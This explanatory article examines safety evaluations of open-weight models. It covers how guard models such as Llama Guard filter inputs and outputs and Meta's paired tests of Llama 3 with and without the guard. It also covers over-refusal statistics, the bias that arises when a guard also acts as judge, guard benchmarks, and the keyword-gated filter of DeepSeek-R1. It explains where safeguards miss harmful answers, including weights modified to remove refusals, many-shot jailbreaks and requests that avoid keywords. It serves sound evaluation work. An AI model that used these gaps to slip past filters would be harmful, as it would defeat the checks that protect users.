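# Safety evaluations of open-weight AI models: the system with its guard model and the raw weights

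## What an open-weight release contains and which configurations can be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Examples are Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are not open-weight, since they run only on servers that their developers or business partners control. A developer that releases weights usually publishes a set of safety results with them, called a release evaluation. It often also recommends using the model with written instructions, a fixed text format, and a separate guard model that filters inputs and outputs.

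Anyone who downloads the weights can leave those parts out. A safety figure therefore describes only the configuration tested, and the same weights may behave differently in another. Researchers have to measure how large the difference is. How much it matters depends partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

### Two requests on their way through a deployment

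A pharmacy chain might run a customer assistant on Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. One user might type "how do I make a bomb?", the sample request in *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Meta's guard model. Another might ask how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day.

The pharmacy had already written a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The prompt is ordinary text and is not stored in the weights. Meta publishes a suggested one for Llama 4 in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, but the deployer has to add it. A system prompt can make a model more or less restrictive, and Meta's is not much of a safety measure. Meta offers it as a way to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, and one of its instructions is not to refuse political prompts.

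The two messages go first to the input guard, which here is Llama Guard 4, a separate download with 12 billion parameters against Scout's 109 billion. It is a language model that Meta trained to classify text rather than hold a conversation. The pharmacy's software gives it the user's message and a list of 14 hazard categories, ranging from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. The guard then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories involved. For the bomb question, the card shows "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons. The guard only produces a label, so the surrounding software has to block an unsafe message by sending back a standard refusal instead of passing the message on. Suppose the guard labels the ibuprofen question "safe".

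The software now puts that question into the chat template, the fixed format in which the model learned to converse. Llama 4's template opens with a start marker, encloses the name of each speaker (system, user or assistant) between two header markers, and closes every turn with another marker. The template is usually released with the weights as a small text file, but it is not part of them, and whoever runs the model can apply, change or skip it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes harmony, the format that the gpt-oss models use. Harmony labels the source of each message, and the models are trained to follow system messages over the developer's messages, and the developer's over the user's, so this behavior is in the weights.

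The model itself comes next. Its weights are a long list of numbers set during training, which WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares to the knobs and dials of a machine. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them, stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file. That file contains everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse. If the input guard had missed the bomb question, the model would probably have declined to answer it anyway.

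That tendency comes from late training. Developers first make a *base model*, which learns to continue text. In Meta's example, a prompt pairs the English and French names of fruit ("apple is pomme"), and the base model continues the list. Developers then train the base model further on conversations to produce a *chat-tuned model*, which Meta calls an instruct model. According to Meta's developer FAQ, the pre-trained (base) models are for general language applications and the instruct models are for dialogue, as in chat bots.

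Refusal training, part of this later stage, teaches the model to turn down harmful requests and, ideally, only those. For Llama 4, Meta used both adversarial and borderline prompts, and strongly emphasized reducing refusals of harmless ones. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the model's initial training text, which limits what the model has learned and not only how it responds.

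The model writes a correct answer about ibuprofen, and the answer goes to the output guard, which is the same Llama Guard download with a different prompt. For an input check the software must leave out the model's response, and for an output check it must include the response and, for context, the user's message. Meta describes the choice between them as a trade-off, in which an input filter catches unsafe content before the model writes anything, whereas an output filter lets the model try to answer an unsafe prompt safely. The output check may well go wrong in the pharmacy's case, because category S6 in Meta's list, "Specialized Advice", covers specialised medical advice. If the guard applies that category to the dosage, the customer gets a refusal even though the model answered correctly.

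Nothing described so far requires a company's servers, but some protections exist only there, such as unpublished filters, logs of past use, and the power to close an account. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that some deployers will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models). Once the weights are released, OpenAI also cannot add mitigations to other people's copies or revoke access to them. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems.

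### What the two rates count

Most of the figures in this field are versions of two fractions.

- Violation rate = adversarial test prompts that draw a response breaking the safety policy ÷ all adversarial test prompts.
- False refusal rate = harmless test prompts that the model refuses or a filter blocks ÷ all harmless test prompts.

If 40 out of 1,000 adversarial prompts draw a forbidden answer, the violation rate is 4%. Neither the violation rate nor the false refusal rate means much alone, because a program that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero and a false refusal rate of 100%. Adding a guard to an otherwise unchanged model can only remove answers, so lowering the violation rate this way usually causes some increase in false refusals. Some developers report the complement of the violation rate. For example, OpenAI's "not_unsafe" metric for gpt-oss is the share of outputs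 that do not break OpenAI's policy, so a higher number is better.

Both fractions also depend on a policy for what counts as harmful. The blocked ibuprofen answer is a false refusal if the tester listed the question as harmless, but the block was correct under the guard's own categories.

### Six configurations

*The Llama 4 Herd (2026)*, an independent survey of what Meta has published, lists five downloads under the Llama 4 name, including a base model, chat-tuned models, a compressed copy and the guard. It recommends that anyone reporting results name the specific download, ideally including the revision. That is good advice, but results also depend on what people do with the files. Together, the choice of file and how it is used give six configurations that a safety figure can describe.

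Most people use an open-weight model as a *hosted service*, through a website or app that someone else runs. A score for the hosted service measures what its users receive, filters included. That score may no longer hold after the test date, because the company can change its filters overnight without changing the weights. Some developers do not host their own open-weight models. OpenAI, for example, does not serve the gpt-oss weights through its API or ChatGPT. DeepSeek offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the two need separate approvals under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, so clearance for the service does not carry over to the weights.

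The *guarded system* consists of the released weights with the developer's recommended template, system prompt and guard model. Its users are customers of businesses that follow the developer's advice, like the pharmacy above. In its model card for Scout, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, Meta writes that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". For common uses such as chat, Meta therefore evaluated Llama models combined with Llama Guard 3, which filtered both prompts and responses. Such a score measures what a deployer who follows the developer's advice can expect, but Meta's test only approximates its current recommended setup, because its documentation now pairs Llama 4 with Llama Guard 4.

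The *raw weights with the chat template* are the configuration without the guard model. Hobbyists, researchers and start-ups short of time run it on their own machines. It may be the easiest configuration to end up with. The example code on Meta's Scout page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, loads the model, applies the template and generates an answer without a guard model. Meta's own demonstration software includes its safeguards by default, but users have to find that software themselves. A score for this configuration measures how well refusal training holds up without other safeguards.

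People also run the *raw weights without the usual template or system prompt*. Often this is an accident: the software applies the wrong format, or a developer writes a new system prompt without thinking about refusals. Sometimes it is an attack. The score then measures how far the refusals depend on the format in which the model learned them. The direction of the effect is not obvious in advance, given that Meta's suggested system prompt is there partly to reduce refusals. A tester also needs to state which piece is missing, since leaving out the system prompt and leaving out the template are separate changes. (The start-up code for Scout keeps the template and sends no system prompt.)

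The users of the *base model* are mostly researchers and companies that want to do their own training, and few people chat with it. Its violation rate is hard to interpret because it has had no refusal training. If it fails to give bomb instructions, it may just have continued the text in some other direction. A more useful test measures what dangerous knowledge the model contains and what somebody could build with it.

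*Modified weights* are weights that someone has changed after release so that the model refuses less, either by further training or by editing the numbers directly. Making them takes some effort, but using them takes little because Hugging Face lists over 6,000 ready-made copies, according to WXXI News. Testers score modified weights on how much help the model can give once its refusals are gone, rather than on how often it refuses. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested modified versions that it had trained for biology and cybersecurity and did not publish.

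The sentence "the model is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these six configurations it describes. The table shows an invented model with plausible outcomes that don't come from any test. The story version of the bomb question is a request for a scene in which a character explains the device step by step.

| Configuration | Plain bomb question | Bomb question as a story | Ibuprofen question |
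| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service | Blocked | Blocked | Answered |
| Guarded system | Blocked | Blocked at output | Blocked at output |
| Raw weights with template | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| Raw weights without template | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Base model | Continues with more questions | Story continues, with instructions | Continues with more questions |
| Modified weights | Answered | Answered | Answered |

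If "safe" means that no bomb instructions reach the person asking, the sentence is true of the hosted service and the guarded system and false of the other four. If it means only that the plain question gets no instructions, it is also true of the raw weights with their template and of the base model, though for the base model only because its output never reached an answer. All of the rows could belong to one release, and all except the base model and the modified weights use the same weights file.

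### Cases that fall between the configurations

A company can host a model without adding a filter. Google offers Llama 4 Scout through a managed interface, and Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E* states that this service does not use Llama Guard, unlike the service for earlier Llama versions. Customers who want the guard must deploy it themselves and send it their prompts and responses. Groq also hosts the model, and its *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* advises customers to consider adding protections such as Llama Guard.

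These are hosted services because someone else runs the computers. Unless the host screens traffic in some other way, a test of the raw weights with the template best predicts what the model will output. The host still controls access, since customers cannot edit the weights and the host can cut them off. Because a hosted model may not be filtered, a tester has to find out which filters are running.

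Adding the guard afterwards does not fully restore the guarded system. Google Cloud lists a context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of about 1.3 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the hosted model and 128,000 for Llama Guard. A customer would have to split a very long document before the guard could check it, and no standard test of the pair covers this. Images raise the same problem because Google's service accepts up to three per request, while the guard, according to Google, accepts only one.

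Compressed copies are harder to classify as raw or modified. The usual compression method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. This changes nearly every weight slightly, although the purpose is not to remove refusals. Scout's 109 billion weights take up about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 55 at 4 bits, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor. Many people who run large models at home can only use compressed copies.

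It seems sensible to count a compressed copy as raw weights, with its precision stated, and to keep "modified" for changes that aim at behaviour. The original's score still isn't necessarily valid for the copy. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces Meta's card for the chat-tuned model, states that Meta ran all reported evaluations on the 16-bit models, although Meta also provides compressed ones. Google's managed service runs an 8-bit version. If a Google customer relies on Meta's evaluation of Llama with Llama Guard 3, their configuration differs from the tested one in two ways, since it has no guard and the numbers in its weights are different. Perhaps the second difference is harmless, but someone would have to test the 8-bit copy to know.

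The problem mostly does not arise with gpt-oss. OpenAI carried out the later stages of training with most of the weights already compressed to 4.25 bits each, and released them in that form. So there is no larger original whose scores a user might mistakenly apply to the compressed version.

In the last case, the pharmacy's engineers respond to complaints about blocked ibuprofen answers by deleting "Specialized Advice" from the guard's list of hazard categories. This takes a minute and requires no retraining, because the categories are text in the guard's prompt. The Llama Guard 4 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* invites deployers to customise them. The pharmacy still runs both the model and the guard, which raises the question of whether this is still a guarded system.

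For thirteen of the 14 categories, the pharmacy's configuration is roughly equivalent to the system with its guard model, though changing the guard's prompt could also shift its judgements in those categories. For specialised advice, the only remaining safeguard is the refusal training in the weights, as with the raw weights used with the template. A single violation rate averaged over all 14 categories would not accurately describe either case. Separate rates for each category would help the pharmacy work out how its configuration behaves. The pharmacy would also have to decide whose policy to use when counting violations, because a correct dosage may break Meta's policy but is what the pharmacy wants its assistant to provide.

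Tailoring a guard in this way is becoming normal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy the deployer supplies, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) also supports custom policies. Mistral's Shieldstral takes yes-or-no questions that the operator writes in plain language and returns a score between zero and one (The Decoder, *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*). The operator then has to choose the score at which to block. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) classifies prompts and responses by risk level and category, so the deployer similarly has to choose which risk levels to block.

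A full list of categories does not guarantee full coverage either. Llama Guard 3 came in several sizes, and Meta warns in the Llama Guard 3 page of its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* that it did not optimise the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, for code interpreter abuse. It directs anyone who needs that category to the 8-billion-parameter version. Two companies could therefore both report running Llama with Llama Guard 3 when only one has a guard suited to catching an attempt to break out of a code sandbox.

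## Measured effect of a guard model: Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard

To measure a guard model's effect, a tester must run the same weights on the same prompts with and without the guard. Meta did this for Llama 3, the generation before Llama 4, and published the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the fullest early measurement of this kind. Meta has since replaced both the model and the guard, so the percentages below do not describe any current release, but the arithmetic behind them still applies to any model with a guard.

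### How Meta ran the test

Meta built private benchmarks from prompts that people wrote for each category of hazard. The adversarial prompts ask for something harmful, such as how to hack voting machines to help a candidate. Some ask plainly, and others use an elaborate jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). The borderline prompts sound similar but have a safe answer, such as a question about stealing the spotlight from an attention-seeking friend. Each language or capability has over 4,000 prompts across both types, and some are conversations with several turns.

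The benchmark measures false refusal rates only on borderline prompts, which are easy to mistake for harmful ones. A pharmacy chatbot that mostly gets questions about opening hours would probably have a much lower rate.

Meta tested the largest model, Llama 3 405B, alone and with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The guard checked only the prompts, only the responses, or both. (Meta's text calls the model alone "the base model" at one point, but it appears to mean the chat-tuned model without a guard, i.e. the raw weights.)

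Meta also tested three competitors, which it did not name because outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. Two were complete hosted systems that Meta accessed through an API. The third was an open model that Meta ran on its own machines without a guard.

### What the guard blocked

Meta reports each result relative to the 405B model alone. Each cell below gives the change in violations, then the change in false refusals. The last column, calculated from Meta's figures, gives the factor by which removing both filters increases violations.

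| Language | Input filter | Output filter | Both filters | Rise in violations without the guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −76% / +95% | −75% / +25% | −86% / +102% | ×7.1 |
| French | −38% / +27% | −45% / +4% | −59% / +29% | ×2.4 |
| German | −57% / +32% | −60% / +14% | −77% / +37% | ×4.3 |
| Hindi | −54% / +60% | −54% / +14% | −71% / +62% | ×3.4 |
| Italian | −34% / +27% | −34% / +5% | −48% / +29% | ×1.9 |
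| Portuguese | −51% / +35% | −57% / +13% | −65% / +39% | ×2.9 |
| Spanish | −41% / +26% | −50% / +10% | −60% / +27% | ×2.5 |
| Thai | −43% / +37% | −39% / +8% | −51% / +39% | ×2.0 |

With both filters, English violations fell by 86% and false refusals slightly more than doubled. Violations fell by 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. Meta reports an average reduction of 65%, which matches the unweighted mean of the eight languages. That average fits Portuguese, but it is 21 points too low for English and 17 points too high for Italian.

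The output filter raised false refusals less than the input filter in all eight languages, and it reduced violations at least as much in every language except English and Thai. In English, the output filter alone cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. Adding the input filter brought the reduction in violations to 86% and the rise in false refusals to 102%. The input filter probably causes more false refusals because it blocks prompts that the model could have answered safely. Meta also found that prompts are much harder to label than responses, for both people and models.

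The guard's input and output filters also catch many of the same violations. In English, the input filter caught 76% of violations, the output filter 75%, and the two together 86%, so 65% must have triggered both. If the filters missed violations independently, together they would miss about 6% (24% × 25%). They missed 14%, so a violation that gets past one filter is more likely than average to get past the other.

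### From relative changes to actual rates

The table does not show how often the system fails. Meta gives the absolute rates only as bars in charts, without printed values. Four quantities are enough to connect the relative changes to the actual rates:

- *v* is the violation rate of the raw weights.
- *r* is the share of those violations that the guard blocks.
- *f* is the false refusal rate of the raw weights.
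- *q* is the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks, out of those the model would have answered.

A violation reaches the user only if the model commits it and the guard misses it. A harmless prompt fails if the model refuses it, or if the model answers and the guard blocks the exchange. Therefore:

- System violation rate = *v*(1 − *r*)
- System false refusal rate = *f* + (1 − *f*)*q*

Suppose the raw weights have a violation rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 4% (illustrative numbers, not Meta's). With the English value of *r*, 0.86, the system's violation rate is 10% × 0.14 = 1.4%. A 102% rise takes false refusals from 4% to about 8.1%, so *q* is about 4.25%. The guard therefore wrongly blocks roughly one in 24 of the borderline prompts that the model would have answered.

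Removing the guard then raises the English violation rate from 1.4% back to 10%, about a sevenfold increase. If the raw rate in Thai were also 10%, the guarded system would have a violation rate of 4.9%, and removing the guard would only double it. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *r*). Since *v* cancels out, the last column of the table doesn't depend on the true raw rates. But those rates still matter to a deployer, because a sevenfold rise could mean going from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 5% to 35%.

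False refusals are more awkward, because their relative rise is (1 − *f*)*q*/*f*, and *f* does not cancel. The same guard looks much stricter when it sits behind a model that rarely refuses. With *q* fixed at 4.25%:

| False refusals, raw weights | False refusals with the guard | Relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.2% | +421% |
| 4% | 8.1% | +102% |
| 20% | 23.4% | +17% |

The guard makes the same mistakes in all three rows. So when Meta reports that the output filter raised false refusals by 25% in English and only 4% in French, the guard may be stricter in English, or the model may have refused more of the French prompts on its own. The relative figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

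Meta did publish some absolute rates for a narrower subject, the cybersecurity risks of the Llama 3 models, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). On borderline cybersecurity requests, the false refusal rate with Llama Guard 3 was 2% with only the output filter and 10% with both the input and output filters, against a baseline that Meta describes as negligible. When *f* is close to zero, the relative increase is very large, but the system's absolute false refusal rate is about *q*, so these figures measure the guard's own strictness.

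All of these results also depend on the guard's cutoff for blocking text. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a deployer can use the probability of the guard's first output token as a score for how likely the text is to be unsafe, and then choose the cutoff. A lower cutoff blocks more violations but also more harmless answers, so *r* and *q* rise together, and each published pair of figures applies to one cutoff.

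### Results by category of harm

Meta also broke down the reductions in English-language violations by hazard category. The table starts with the categories where the two filters together reduced violations the most.

| Category | Input filter | Output filter | Both filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Sexual content | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% |
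| Non-violent crimes | −80% | −80% | −100% |
| Intellectual property | −88% | −100% | −100% |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% |
| Sex-related crimes | −75% | −75% | −88% |
| Violent crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% |
| Specialised advice | −70% | −70% | −70% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −62% | −31% | −62% |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% |
| Child sexual exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% |

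The row for indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological and nuclear) shows no effect from the guard because the violation and false refusal rates were too low for the evaluation to measure. A footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives this explanation and adds that the rates are not necessarily zero. The raw weights almost never broke the policy on these prompts, so the guard had nothing measurable to remove. If *v* measures as zero, *v*(1 − *r*) is zero for every value of *r*, so the test cannot measure the guard's effect in this category.

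"Too low to measure" could still leave room for a rate that matters. Suppose half of the 4,000 English prompts were adversarial and Meta spread them evenly over 13 categories. Each category would then have about 150, and seeing no violations in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. (Meta studied weapons separately, in trials of whether Llama 3 helped people plan attacks.)

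Some indirect evidence suggests that guards of this family recognise content about weapons. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reproduces scores for the version of the guard that also reads images. That version reached an F1 of 0.995 on responses about indiscriminate weapons. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the guard's flags that are correct, with *recall*, the share of unsafe texts that it flags, and a perfect score is 1. The result comes from a different guard and a different test, so it makes a complete failure by Llama Guard 3 on weapons less likely but does not rule it out.

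The 100% reductions also call for caution. Meta does not report the number of violations behind each row, but the percentages look like fractions of small numbers. For hate, 36%, 82% and 91% match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11. For privacy, 40%, 60% and 60% match 2, 3 and 3 out of 5. Larger numbers in the same proportions would also fit. If the counts are this small, one more missed violation would change the privacy figure by 20 percentage points, and a 100% reduction might rest on a handful of answers.

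Meta intends the category results to help deployers decide which categories to switch on. The pharmacy that deleted "Specialized Advice" from its guard's list could see from these results that it was giving up a 70% reduction in that category's violations, which would roughly triple as a result (at least with the older guard and model). It could not tell how many false refusals it would avoid, because Meta gives only one false refusal figure for all categories together.

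The guard's measured effect can vary widely within nominally the same category. With both filters, it removed every measured violation by the 405B model in non-violent crimes, a category that includes hacking. On a benchmark of requests for help with cyberattacks, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports a reduction of only 50.4% for the same model and guard, also with both filters, and 53.9% for the 70B model. For the 405B model, *r* was therefore close to 1 on one set of prompts and about one half on the other. It is best treated as a property of the guard, the model and the prompts together.

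### "At least as safe" as the hosted competitors

Meta concludes that Llama 3 with Llama Guard is "at least as safe" as both hosted competitors in every supported language, and possibly safer. It also reports competitive false refusal rates. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between a hosted service and its own copy of Llama with the guard, because both are complete systems.

The claim does not carry over to the raw weights. In the example above, a guarded Llama with an English violation rate of 1.4% would beat a hosted service at 2%, but without its guard the same model would have five times the hosted service's rate. The claim would hold in English without the guard only if the competitor's violation rate were at least seven times the guarded system's, and Meta does not claim a gap that large.

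Meta's multilingual evaluation compares Llama 3 without a guard model with the open competitor, which also ran without one. Llama 3 had a significantly lower violation rate and a higher false refusal rate. The lower violation rate is an advantage for anyone worried about misuse, but part of it may come from a general tendency to refuse more often.

Long prompts are an exception. Meta tested questions about long documents that contain material open to misuse. It also tested many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with unsafe requests. On these tests Llama 3 405B did better than one of the hosted systems on both rates, with or without the guard. Compared with the other hosted system it was significantly safer but refused more harmless prompts. Meta had trained the model specifically against many-shot attacks of up to 256 examples. This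 protection is in the weights, so it remains when the guard is gone. (Meta measured no false refusals for the many-shot test, because it has no borderline prompts.)

The tests also favored Llama throughout. Meta wrote the prompts and the policy, and trained the guard on the hazard categories that inspired the benchmarks. It also used findings from its red team, the staff who attack the model to find weaknesses, in both the benchmarks and the safety training. If a hosted competitor's rules allowed some financial advice that Meta counts as a violation, the competitor would lose points for following them. In the Llama Guard 3 model card, Meta similarly warns that each guard model tends to do better on tests that match its own policy. Because the benchmarks are private and the competitors anonymous, nobody outside Meta can check how large Llama's advantage was.

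### When one guard is both filter and judge

Testers often use a model to decide which responses count as violations, because people take a long time to read thousands of responses for each language and configuration. A guard model is an obvious candidate because it already labels text as safe or unsafe, but this becomes a problem when the system under test uses the same guard as a filter.

In the extreme case, an output filter blocks everything the guard labels unsafe, and the same guard with the same settings then judges the remaining answers. It will find no violations. The result is meaningless because the system gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the guard missed.

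Meta does not specify who or what judged the answers behind its two tables. If Llama Guard 3 had judged them with the same settings it used as a filter, the output filter would show a 100% reduction in every language, but the reported reduction is 75% in English and 34% in Italian.

A judge that is merely related to the guard would cause a subtler error. Suppose the raw weights produce 100 harmful answers and the guard catches 70. Because the judge makes some of the same mistakes as the guard, it misses 20 of the remaining 30. It therefore counts 80 violations without the guard and 10 with it, a reduction of 87.5% instead of the true 70%. The tester would overestimate the guard's effect and underestimate the violation rate of the raw weights.

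It is unclear whether a similar problem affected Meta's results. Llama 3 labeled some of the training data for Llama Guard 3, and Meta used Llama 3 70B to judge a separate test of phishing messages. If a Llama 3 model also judged the safety benchmarks, its mistakes probably overlapped with the guard's. Using human judges would mostly avoid this problem.

Outside testers also use Llama Guard as a judge. *LLaMA Guard 3*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, describes a test in which a model's score is the fraction of its responses that Llama Guard 3 labels safe. This is a reasonable low-effort test for raw weights, although a model that refuses everything would score very well. A system that already filters its outputs with Llama Guard 3 would score close to 100%, because the same model does both the filtering and the judging.

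Switching to a newer guard only partly solves this. QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4* uses the same scoring with the later model as judge, but Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, so the two generations are likely to share some errors. Having people label a sample of the responses that the filter let through would be a better check, because any harmful responses it missed would be among them.

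### Guards since Llama Guard 3

Testers usually evaluate later guards as classifiers, without a chat model. They run the guard on texts with known labels and count how many it labels correctly. Recall corresponds to *r* in the formulas above, and the false positive rate (the share of safe texts that the guard flags) corresponds to *q*, but both are measured on the tester's collection of texts instead of a particular model's answers.

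Meta's results for Llama Guard 3 show how much this exception matters. As a classifier of English responses, it had a recall of 93%, but as an output filter on Llama 3 405B, it removed 75% of English violations. For the other languages together, recall was about 80%, while the output filter removed between 34% and 60% of violations. Refusal training had probably already dealt with the obvious cases, leaving the hard ones for the guard.

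The classifier scores and the paired test also rank languages differently. French had the highest F1 score of the seven non-English languages in the Llama Guard 3 card, at 0.943, compared with 0.877 for German. But in the paired test with both filters, the guard removed 77% of German violations and only 59% of French ones.

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, released with Llama 4 in 2025, gives classifier scores but no figures for a model with and without the guard. For output filtering in English, recall was 69% and the false positive rate was 11%. Across seven other languages, recall averaged 43% and the false positive rate averaged 3%. Recall was 41% for prompts with one image and 61% for those with several. Meta says that in some internal tests the input filter reduced violations more than the output filter did but also raised refusals more, though it gives no numbers for these tests.

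Meta measured the new guard's 69% recall on a different test from the one on which Llama Guard 3 scored 93%. On the newer test, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of only about 65%, so the new guard was slightly better. The same guard's recall can apparently vary this much depending on which texts the tester chooses.

An independent comparison had similar results. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples that they generated from over 150 real safety policies in areas such as finance and programming. The table gives recall for five of the guards in three areas.

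| Guard | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 49% | 8% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 61% | 29% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 1% | 23% | 52% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 61% | 56% | 81% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86% | 55% | 90% |

The F1 of IBM's guard in finance was also about 0.90, so it did not get its result there by flagging everything. Newer guards were not always better. On examples based on the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 60% and Llama Guard 4 only 3%. Kang and colleagues also found that all the guards remained vulnerable to attacks optimised against them.

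These scores are low partly because the tests include rules that the guards were not trained to enforce. The 14 hazard categories on which Meta trained its guard may not cover breaches of data protection law or of a bank's compliance rules. A deployer who needs those rules enforced would still find the guard useless for that purpose, but the scores don't mean that ShieldGemma misses 99% of what Google designed it to catch. The results also don't measure how much any of these guards would reduce violations by a particular open-weight model.

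Reporting on Mistral's Shieldstral has the same gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports Mistral's statement that the guard matches models seven times its size. This compares the guard with other guards, but a deployer also needs to know how the chat model behaves with the guard in place.

The model's own violation rate, *v*, can matter more than the choice of guard. The same article reports a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it received. If a model complies with every harmful request, *v* is close to 100% and the system's violation rate is roughly 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of violations the guard blocks. A guard that blocks 86% of violations would let 14% through, and one that blocks half, as Llama Guard 3 did on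 cyberattack requests, would let half through. The true value of *r* might well be higher for GLM-5.2, because its violations would include many that are obvious and easy to catch. Measuring it would require testing the model and guard together, because it can't be determined from the guard's classifier score alone.

Meta's Llama 3 results remain the clearest example of a developer publishing figures for its model both with and without a separately released guard. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 reports only the guard's results as a classifier. It is less clear whether Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen team have published comparable figures for their guards. They have an excuse if they haven't, because a guard meant for use with any model has no single raw violation rate as a baseline, but they could test it with two or three popular open-weight models and report the absolute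 rates. DeepSeek has published a slightly different comparison, of its R1 model with and without the filters of its hosted service.

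## DeepSeek-R1 with and without the filters of its hosted service

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before its final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights in January 2025 and also runs the model as a hosted service. The safety appendix of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also accompanied the paper's publication in *Nature* that September, reports results for the model with and without the service's filters. Only DeepSeek runs this filtered service, whereas anyone could assemble the guarded system in Meta's Llama 3 comparison. The appendix also reports results with and without the filters for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that shares a base model with R1.

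### How the service checks a conversation

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. It runs after each round of conversation, in two stages:

1. Software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that are common in ethical and safety matters. If nothing matches, the check ends.
2. If a keyword matches, the software puts the user's message and the model's answer into a prewritten review prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3. V3 checks the answer against 11 safety standards, writes a short analysis and lists the standards that the answer breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

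The first stage takes little compute, and most everyday conversations presumably never reach the second. The standards cover familiar subjects such as weapons, hacking and self-harm, but also compliance with local law, earthquake predictions, and promises the assistant cannot keep, such as phoning the user. Under the first standard, V3 must watch for jailbreaks and count harmful content as a violation even if it carries a disclaimer.

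V3 reviews an answer only if the request contains a term on the keyword list, so the system misses any harmful answer to a request without one. Let *k* be the share of the model's violations whose prompts match a keyword, and *s* the share of those that V3 catches. The share of violations the system blocks is then *r* = *k* × *s*, so *r* cannot exceed *k*.

### Six public benchmarks, one of them paired

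DeepSeek reports scores on six public benchmarks, where a higher score means safer behavior. Simple Safety Tests, Anthropic Red Team and Do-Not-Answer consist mainly of harmful requests. BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with legitimate ones that a cautious model might refuse. HarmBench covers many kinds of harmful requests, including requests for copyrighted text.

Only HarmBench and the average of all six have a separate score for the raw weights, which DeepSeek calls the pure model.

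| Model and what DeepSeek scored | HarmBench, hosted service | HarmBench, raw weights | Average, hosted service | Average, raw weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 89.3 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| R1, chain of thought hidden | 96.3 | 58.0 | 96.0 | 89.7 |
| V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 | 96.3 | 91.5 |

The averages understate the filter's importance. Without it, R1's HarmBench score falls by 54 points, but its average across all six benchmarks falls by only 9 because both averages use the same scores for the other five.

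DeepSeek copied four of those five scores in April 2025 from HELM, Stanford University's public evaluation platform. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, later retrieved HELM's results for R1, and the four scores match DeepSeek's after rounding. HELM's HarmBench score for R1 was 0.47, or 47 on DeepSeek's scale. That is so far below the hosted service's 89.3 that HELM probably tested R1 without DeepSeek's filters. If so, the 95.0 average for the hosted service combines four scores of an unfiltered model with a filtered HarmBench score, so it doesn't measure any single configuration.

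HELM's 47 and DeepSeek's 35 can both be right because they come from different test procedures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that HELM gives the model each request directly and grades the reply with its own safety classifier, while the original benchmark wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a judge based on Llama 2 13B. DeepSeek followed the official method, except that it found this judge unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o.

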